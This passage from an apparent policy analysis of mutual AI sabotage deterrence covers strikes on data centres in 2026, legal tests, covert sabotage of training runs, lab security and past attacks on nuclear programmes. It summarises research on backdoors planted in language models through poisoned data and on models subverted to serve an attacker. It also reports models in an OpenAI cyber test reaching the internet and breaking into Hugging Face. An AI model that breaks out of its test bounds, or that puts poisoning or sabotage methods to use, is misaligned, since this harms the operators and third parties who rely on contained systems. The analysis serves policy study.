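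EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects elsewhere in the Gulf has generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the company was reluctant to disclose all their locations. Demand for computing power has so far outweighed a danger that the industry now recognises.

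### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. By the time Ukraine retaliated in October, strikes had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. The consequences varied with the owner's preparations. After a strike in Kyiv on 25 September, the telecommunications company Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. A day later, a strike forced Cosmonova, another provider in the city, to shut its data centre, which interrupted several television channels. *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (Meduza, 2026) describes both cases.

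Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five large data centres, at Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and in Vladimir on 11 October. The strikes started a fire at Sasovo, disabled several modules in Kaluga and stopped all work in Vladimir. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) describes failures in payment, taxi, food delivery and music services, and trouble at supermarkets and online shops that relied on Yandex's cloud. On 14 October a drone hit a data centre in Balakovo that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. On 18 October another hit a data centre belonging to the internet company VK, which said its services kept working normally.

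According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, someone familiar with Yandex's systems told the news outlet The Bell that the company could cope with losing one data centre, would have serious problems after losing two, and might be unable to run its core services after losing three. The first strikes use up the owner's spare capacity, so later ones do more damage.

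Even so, Yandex restored its key services by the end of October. It opened a new cloud zone at a secret location in 13 days, which normally takes months. It permanently lost 2.84 per cent of its cloud customers' data and recovered the rest. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Hardware was slower to replace. An industry source quoted in the newspaper Kommersant expected some deliveries to take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

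Networks of fake accounts that used Yandex's computers recovered even faster. Ukrainian officials who track Russian propaganda found that those aimed at foreign audiences were back in about 12 hours, and those aimed at Ukrainians within two days. UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers* reports the officials' guess that the operators had backup capacity or quickly moved to other servers. Ukraine's government had reason to exaggerate the success of the strikes, which makes its officials' admission of a quick recovery more credible.

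Early reports suggested that Ukraine had also destroyed Russia's best AI hardware. Two of Yandex's three supercomputers were at Sasovo and the third was in Vladimir. Yandex trains its language models on these machines, which use Nvidia A100 chips that are hard for Russia to replace under sanctions. After the fire at Sasovo, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* rated the machines' chances of survival as low. But later in October, Yandex said that all three were undamaged and were already being set up at new sites.

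That is the company's own account, and CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) notes that Yandex gave no date for restarting the supercomputers. If the account is true, the strikes interrupted the use of scarce chips for weeks or longer but did not destroy them. To deprive Russia of the chips permanently, Ukraine would have had to hit the right halls and burn the equipment inside, or strike again before Yandex could move it.

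Russia has continued its own campaign, attacking a data centre in Dnipro with drones on 2 December. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) does not establish how badly the centre was damaged or whether the owner could repair it.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The usual legal test for a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and many states that never joined the treaty accept broadly the same test as customary law. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre is ordinarily a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if an army processes intelligence there, even when most of its customers are civilians. The attacker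 must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it expects the harm to them to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Russia's defence ministry says that the Dnipro data centre gave Ukrainian forces fast internet for handling intelligence and satellite images, and it has made similar claims about several other targets. If these claims are true, the sites may have been military objectives. Iran's complaint about Amazon is legally weaker, because a company's work for the American armed forces does not turn every building it owns into a military objective. A site's status depends on how the armed forces use, or plan to use, that particular site. Outsiders can rarely check this, since servers for a bank and servers for an air force look alike.

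A data centre's surroundings can make the intended target even harder to identify. Yandex's Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defence industry, and it was unclear which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

The legality of a disabling attack on an AI project is harder to judge. "Purpose" in the treaty covers intended future use, so a cluster that a government was building to plan military operations might qualify as a military objective. A company's training run is a more doubtful case if its military value is only a possibility. The test applies only within an armed conflict. In peacetime the attacker would first have to justify using force at all, which the United Nations Charter permits only in self-defence or with the Security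 Council's approval. Most international lawyers reject self-defence against a threat that is not imminent, and MAIM's physical attacks would usually be responses to such threats.

### What carries over to the United States and China

None of the 2026 strikes was an attempt to stop a frontier AI project. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) described the Sberbank strike as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions, but Sberbank says Russian developers are six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at as much as three to five years. President Zelensky spoke of responding to Russia's strikes in kind.

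The cases are therefore good evidence about what explosives do to buildings, power supplies and cloud services, but weaker evidence about how long a strike would delay a rich AI developer that had prepared for one. They offer almost no evidence about whether a government would order such a strike in peacetime, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

Frontier sites are also much bigger. The Kaluga data centre has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to the Ukrainian drone maker quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Stargate UAE's first phase is to have about 16 times as much, and the whole campus about 80 times. Drones disabled only some of Kaluga's modules, and a similar raid on a gigawatt campus might leave most halls standing. An attacker would do better to hit the substations and cooling plant that many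 halls share. A site with several independent power connections would be harder to shut down this way.

Distance protects data centres in the United States far more than it protected those attacked in 2026. The Gulf data centres are at most a few hundred kilometres from Iran, and the Yandex sites are a few hundred kilometres from Ukraine. The American mainland is roughly 9,000 kilometres from China, beyond the range of the drones used in either war, and China has no air bases nearby. It could try to fire cruise missiles from submarines or ships, or to smuggle drones into the country. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and launched them from lorries at bombers, some of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Such an operation takes long preparation and might work only once.

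The United States can reach China more easily because it has long-range bombers and bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam, although many Chinese data centres are far inland and China's air defences are strong. In 2026, some drones got through the air defences of both Russia, which has one of the world's largest networks, and the Gulf states, which had American interceptors. The United States has few ground-based air defences at home because it has relied on its distance from adversaries for protection. A small number of smuggled drones might therefore meet little resistance at an American data centre.

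If a frontier developer lost a training cluster, it could recover some capacity by switching to training some of the many AI chips it uses to answer customers' requests. Yandex already switches servers this way on a small scale. According to CNews, an automatic system assigns servers to model training in the evening, when fewer people are using them. American companies have far more chips to redistribute. They would lose revenue and annoy customers, but a government could order them to do it if it thought national survival was at stake.

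Copies held elsewhere would protect the model itself. Yandex's file-storage service could return a file as long as one copy was reachable at any site. Russia's strict rules on keeping data within the country limit its firms' use of foreign backups, while Ukrainian providers have used servers in the European Union, as Mint reports. A government that required AI companies to keep their weights within the country would also limit where they could store copies, though a large country would still have many possible sites.

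### Vulnerable sites and numerous targets

The wars of 2026 largely support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that surface data centres are easy to disable, at least within range of an enemy's drones. They are also consistent with Mazarr's objection that hundreds of targets are too many to hit without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which borders Russia, struck about five Russian data centres in October, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

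These claims are compatible, because a country might be unable to protect any particular data centre and still have too many for an enemy to destroy. But they differ on how many an attacker would need to hit. Suppose a rival owns 300 data centres, five of them large enough to train a frontier model, and each attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling its target. These invented numbers illustrate how quickly the task gets harder as the number of targets grows.

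| Sites the attacker must disable | Chance that one raid disables all of them | Chance after a second raid on any survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 44% |
| 300 | practically zero | practically zero |

MAIM's defenders have something like the first row in mind, and Mazarr has the last. Which row applies depends partly on whether developers can train a frontier model across many sites. Google trained its first Gemini model in 2023 on chips in several data centres, so a single campus is not strictly necessary. Spreading a run over hundreds of small sites would be much harder, because the chips must keep exchanging results and slow connections leave them idle. If engineers solve that problem, an attacker will have to hit far more targets.

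An attacker might settle for slowing its rival down, which requires fewer hits. If the five big campuses held half of the rival's AI chips and the rival could use all the rest for training, losing the campuses would make a training run limited by computing power take about twice as long. Yandex's experience suggests that the rival could restore some capacity within weeks, while the Gulf cases suggest that repairing badly damaged sites could take more than half a year, especially under continued attack.

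One successful raid on a few data-centre campuses might delay a rival's frontier training by some months, which could matter a great deal near the end of a close race. To stop training for longer, the attacker would have to find and strike each repaired or replacement site, which would mean a bombing campaign against a nuclear-armed state.

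## Cyber, insider and supply-chain sabotage

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI project without bombing it can interfere with its training, equipment, power, staff or supplies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour covert methods partly because some leave few traces and should cause little diplomatic trouble. They do not estimate how long each method would delay the victim. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier project, so the figures below are rough judgements based on how the systems work and on accidents and attacks elsewhere.

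| Means | When the owner would notice | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled training run | Days if the damage is crude, months if it is subtle | Days to a few months |
| Failing equipment | Minutes for each fault, weeks or more for the deliberate cause | Days to weeks |
| Power or cooling cut by hackers | Minutes | Hours to days, or many months if large equipment breaks |
| Compromised staff | Often weeks or months | Weeks to months, including the search for other damage |
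| Interrupted supply of chips or chipmaking tools | Days for a stoppage, weeks or months for hidden defects | Little at first, then months or years for new clusters |

### What covert action could delay

When sabotage spoils a training run, developers lose the work done since the last sound copy of the model, plus the time they need to find the cause. They lose about ten days if they notice after three days and investigate for a week, and three months if they notice after two months and investigate for a month.

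Sabotage does the most damage when it goes undetected, but serious harm to a model is hard to hide. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers constantly measure performance, and crude tampering with the weights causes a sudden jump in errors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training results are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to recognize. But a shortfall in performance that could be mistaken for bad luck may be too small to matter.

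This kind of sabotage is harder than research on poisoned training data can make it look. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models of very different sizes. A model with a backdoor works normally without the trigger. Making a model worse at everything would probably take far more bad data, and an outsider who posts that data online cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters.

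Subversion also fits MAIM badly, because a state that had secretly made its rival's model loyal to itself would want the project to finish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody has yet established that such tampering is feasible in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it.

Sabotage is easier to disguise as equipment failure because large clusters fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, a cluster of about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. A saboteur who made such faults somewhat more common might escape notice for weeks, but the delay would be modest. If the extra faults wasted 10 per cent of a cluster's time, a 100-day run would take 111 days. At 30 per cent, it would take 143 days, but engineers would probably find the cause before the run ended, because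 idle chips are expensive.

The owner notices a power or cooling failure within minutes, and can usually fix it quickly if nothing has broken. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the grid companies restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise at an American think tank in which an AI agent playing China attacked ports on the US West Coast, causing a simulated disruption of three to five days. Malware can also wreck machinery, as Stuxnet did to Iranian centrifuges. A project that lost its large transformers this way would wait as long for replacements as it would after a missile strike.

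An insider can reach systems that outsiders cannot. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with an internal training project in June and July 2024, apparently out of anger over how the company allocated resources. It dismissed the intern in August. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and said its official projects were unaffected. The intern denied involvement. Fortune (2024) described social media posts claiming as much as $10 million in damage. Some posts alleged that the saboteur attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing about it.

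If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee without state backing disrupted a research project for up to two months. An intelligence service could give a recruit better tools and be more patient. Finding the sabotage would cause further delay, because the company would have to recheck the saboteur's work and might restrict everyone else's access.

Sabotage of chip factories acts more slowly. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so a factory may not discover a defect introduced early until it tests the finished product. TSMC has had two major accidents and recovered from each within months. In 2018, a computer virus halted several of its factories for up to about three days. In 2019, a contaminated chemical ruined enough of its production to cut one quarter's revenue by roughly $550 million.

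The resulting shortage would delay a project's next cluster. Interrupting the supply of chipmaking machines would take longer still to have an effect, since existing factories could keep running until they needed parts or servicing, but it could then delay new factories by a year or more. The United States and its allies already openly restrict China's access to chips and tools, so they have less need for sabotage. China has more reason to consider sabotage, and because of the restrictions it would lose fewer advanced chips than the United States if TSMC's output fell.

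### Threats that disappear when revealed

A way into a computer network often stops working once the target learns about it, whereas a missile still works after an enemy learns about it. The target may also close the way in unknowingly, by installing an update, changing a password or replacing a supplier. To hold a project at risk by cyber means, a state therefore has to keep finding new ways in. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether repeated sabotage could exhaust the available methods, since the victim learns from each attack what to fix.

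Cyber threats are awkward deterrents. A threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, as *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to guarantee retaliation but doesn't tell anyone in time. If a state merely claims to have a secret capability, its rival may not believe it. A demonstration is convincing but may show the rival what to fix. During the 1960s, the United States secretly became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

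States do sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) argues that, during a long peacetime rivalry, a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it can replace it or if the rival will struggle to counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic. It had other ways to listen, and changing communications would have been slow and expensive for Soviet air defence.

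By these tests, a state should hide most of its software attacks on AI companies, because the companies can fix a known flaw within days. It can talk more freely about a rival's dependence on large transformers or imported chips, which the rival would need years to end. The threats a state can most easily advertise are therefore the most physical or the slowest to take effect.

A state could try to reveal a capability while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked but feeding them false details. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach and adds that a completely secret weapon may work less well than expected because nobody has practised using it in realistic conditions. A saboteur could rehearse on its own cluster, but its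 rival's cluster would differ in ways it might not know about.

A state might demonstrate that it can sabotage a rival's AI project by interrupting the rival's cluster for an hour and then privately claiming responsibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state has five independent ways into the project, each with a 40 per cent chance of working when needed. The chance that at least one works is 92 per cent. The demonstration uses up one of them, and the victim's search for intruders cuts the chance for each of the others to 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of the remaining four works is then 59 per cent.

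The demonstration has made the state less able to disable the project, but it may also strengthen deterrence. If the rival previously put the danger at 20 per cent and now puts it at 59, it has more reason to stop. The effect will fade as the rival improves its security, so the state would have to find new ways in and perhaps demonstrate again.

Secrecy can also lead the government making the threat to misjudge its own capabilities. Green and Long note that very few American officials know about all the country's secret programmes, and that players in classified war games often have to assume that unexplained capabilities will work. A leader deciding whether to threaten a rival's AI project could easily overestimate what their own hackers can do.

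### Anonymous sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage deters poorly if the victim cannot tell who did it. They expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since an AI system could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. The MAIM defender who commented on their article replied that MAIM is about attacks on AI projects by any means, and that a missile strike is easy to trace.

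Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of failure deters a state, whoever the saboteur is. This argument is stronger when a project has several enemies. In the earlier example, a state put its chance of being disabled by one rival at about 34 per cent. If three rivals each had that chance and acted independently, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 71 per cent, just above the 70 per cent needed to deter racing in the first case. But the rivals would face the same defences, so their chances of success would not be independent. Each rival might also leave the risky work to the others.

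Banerjee and Aarne count the risk of being identified among the main things that deter states from sabotage, so anonymity makes a threat of sabotage more believable. But Schelling thought every threat also needs an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies, and an anonymous saboteur cannot give one. If a state doesn't know whose demands it is meeting, it cannot know whether pausing its project will end the attacks. The saboteur can solve this by identifying itself privately, but that exposes it to retaliation.

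Victims can often identify an attacker eventually, though perhaps too late to affect a crisis. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and the British and American governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. Intelligence agencies may reach a private judgement much sooner.

### How well laboratories are protected

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. The first two deal with amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The upper three are meant to stop

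- cybercrime syndicates and insider threats (level 3),
- most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations (level 4), and
- most of those organisations' top-priority operations (level 5).

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, so a determined state could probably get in. Some have made elementary mistakes. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic has also adopted some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. In December, the Financial Times reported gaps in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection against state spies, according to the Greek-language site To Thema Online.

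Reaching security level 5, the highest level, will take time, partly because it involves buildings and hardware that companies must plan years ahead. IFP, an American think tank, judged that the United States would need years to protect AI systems from hostile states even if national security depended on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, to write a standard for level 5.

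People are a particular weakness. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to research ideas, which exist in conversations and memories as well as files. The experts consulted for the paper rated human spying as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The two highest levels might require government vetting of staff, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, all of which could slow research.

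Barnett and Scher think a regime of mutual sabotage needs security good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let states in. RAND's Level 3 comes close, but the RAND levels measure protection against theft, and an intruder who can copy a file cannot necessarily corrupt a training run without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their services running but have paid too little attention to hidden changes in their models. Much of the public evidence also concerns American companies, whereas MAIM would require China's laboratories to be vulnerable too.

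### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI systems now find security flaws fast enough to affect both attackers and defenders. In June 2026, intelligence agencies said in a joint statement that there were months, not years, left to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models combined stolen passwords with previously unknown flaws, according to CSIS. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. By September, it had concluded that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and planned to limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI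 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

In an August letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms predicted that AI attacks would become more frequent and more complicated in the following months. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) also quotes their view that a "defenders' window" is open, in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have built up for years. Defenders will have to work quickly, because *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

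AI changes both of Green and Long's conditions for revealing a capability. An attacker that can quickly find another way in loses less by revealing one, so it is freer to demonstrate what it can do. But its rival can also find and fix the flaw faster, so the demonstration may impress the rival only briefly. Cyber threats become more useful as deterrents if flaws are found faster than they are fixed, but saboteurs may eventually find no way in if AI lets companies fix their software thoroughly.

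Flaws in cryptography take longer to repair. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Mythos Preview helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Those results did not affect systems in use. In December 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, withheld their methods, and advised everyone to switch to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same switch, as reported in ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

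Both companies had planned to spend several years on their own switch and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A state that discovered the same weaknesses could have months to exploit them, even against companies that knew of the danger. Depending on which algorithms are affected, it might read protected messages or pass off malicious software as a genuine update. OpenAI and Anthropic warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

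The two companies learned of the weaknesses before the public because they were testing models that nobody else had. If a leading project can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws, a rival with weaker AI may find it hardest to break in when it most wants to. The rival might steal the model or find a flaw that the leader's AI had missed. It could also bribe employees or target power lines and chip suppliers, and better software alone would not prevent this.

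## What attacks on nuclear programmes delayed and provoked

When Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM in September 2025, they likened it to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. American and Israeli aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites three months earlier, and both countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026. States have attacked nuclear programmes since 1942, when British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's reactor research. Some later attacks did far more damage, but few ended the programmes they targeted, and one seems to have turned a government's interest in nuclear technology into a determined effort to build a bomb.

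### Osirak and al-Kibar

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and was helping to build near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs. France then refused to keep helping Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

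Iraq may not have been trying to build a bomb at the time of the Osirak raid. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by the same historian, says that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience its scientists would need if the country later acquired a reactor that was free of international inspections and better at making plutonium. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam responded to the raid by committing ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. The new programme concentrated on enriching uranium, which was technically harder for Iraq but easier to hide. The programme was grossly inefficient, but it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon when the Gulf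 War interrupted it in 1991.

Israel's share of the blame for this depends on what Saddam would have done without the raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged Osirak in 1980, so he had other reasons to want a bomb. Defenders of the raid can also point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But the raid replaced a civilian project that inspectors could visit with a secret one. In 1991, American bombing missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

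An attack adds to the work a project has left, but it may also make the owner work faster. In an invented example, a project has five years of work left and an attack destroys two years of completed work. If the owner then works one and a half times as fast, it will finish the remaining seven years of work in about four years and eight months, slightly sooner than if nobody had attacked. If the project had been six months from completion, the owner would have had to work five times as fast to make up the same loss. An early attack is therefore more likely than a late one to bring completion forward, provided that the owner wants to continue.

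Syria apparently did not. In 2007, it was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US air force could do so easily but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the strike itself that September, before the reactor started operating. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis, treats the start of operation as the deadline for attacking any reactor. An attacker would face no such deadline with a data centre, because bombing one does not release radioactive material.

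Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, and its silence probably reduced the pressure on Syria's government to respond. Syria is not known to have tried again, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway.

The Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the attacked state's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that starting again isn't worthwhile. A state that can already produce its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and it has influential people with an interest in rebuilding. The attack also gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. On this view, Syria was a promising target and Iran was a poor one.

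### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. The malware changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

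Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to two years. In 2012, the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran soon replaced the broken centrifuges and that its production of low-enriched uranium grew during 2010.

The estimates differ partly because people compared Iran's production with different things. Production was higher than the year before, which suggests no delay, but well below what the installed centrifuges could have produced if they had all worked properly. Nobody can say exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke, because they were unreliable and Iran ordinarily replaced up to a tenth of them each year. Sanctions and poor materials also slowed the programme, and officials who had supported the operation had an interest in attributing the delay to it.

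In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay disputed the popular view that cyberattacks help the weak against the strong. Stuxnet was so complicated that it took the resources of powerful states to build, and they used it on a weaker one. China and the United States have such resources, but if either attacked the other, its target would have far more engineers and money than Iran had.

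### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, the United States struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, partly with bombs designed to explode deep underground. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

President Trump said Iran's nuclear programme had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at only months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was closer to two years. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) reports later US intelligence estimates. Before the attacks, Iran could probably have built a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards it would have needed about nine months to a year, a difference of six months between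 the midpoints.

Independent judgements also varied. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the strikes had delayed Iran "considerably", but that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* predicted that Israel's opening strikes would cause a slight and probably temporary setback.

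The American figures measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Just Security notes that, before the strikes, American intelligence had consistently found that Iran was not trying to build one. Lengthening that time makes little difference if Iran never tries, and the attacks may have made it more likely to try.

The American estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of war. The United States had mostly attacked Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. There were also few major nuclear targets left that aircraft could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Iran's enriched uranium is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

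The real setback could be larger than the estimate. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, believes Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has argued that Iran is less able to protect its nuclear sites now that it has lost air defences.

In June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan but has been unable to check. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that more than eight tonnes of less enriched uranium are also unaccounted for. Inspectors used to visit Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, but in the autumn of 2026 they could visit only the power station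 at Bushehr.

The bombing also prevented the first inspection of a new enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when Israel attacked. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, 2026). A deputy foreign minister also suspected that the request to inspect the bombed sites was a way to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). The threats have given Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse inspections. This is a difficulty for MAIM, whose proponents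 hope that threats will lead to inspections.

Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities. Iran may have given up on them, be waiting for the war to end, or be working elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026) describes satellite images of unusually fast construction at a new mountain site, whose purpose is unclear. Trump has threatened to bomb another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, if the United States resumes its strikes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible* (2026) reports that he said he could tell the Iranians this because they could do nothing about it. He also said the United States had seen no real activity there.

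Iran's retaliation was much more restrained in 2025 than in 2026. In 2025, it fired missiles at Israel for 12 days and killed about 30 people, but it answered the American strikes with a single volley at a base in Qatar, after giving warning. The 2026 war began with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and attacked the Gulf states, including their data centres. By late November, 23 American service members had died. Iran apparently treated a brief American raid on nuclear sites very differently from an attempt to destroy its leadership. That somewhat supports the idea that a limited attack can stay limited, although the bigger war followed only eight months later.

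The threat of attack did not stop Iran from reaching the point where it could build a bomb within months. Israel had shown in 1981 and 2007 that it would bomb reactors, and American presidents had said for years that all options were open. Iran dispersed and buried its facilities and went on enriching uranium. It may still have held back from building a weapon, since American intelligence and the IAEA think it stopped designing a warhead in 2003. But stopping there did not protect it from attack, so the threat lacked what Schelling thought every threat needs, a promise not to attack if the other side complies.

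### When states attack and what they gain

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting such cases after the attack on Syria. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers the years 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. States were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure for the effect of past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the pattern would hold in new cases.

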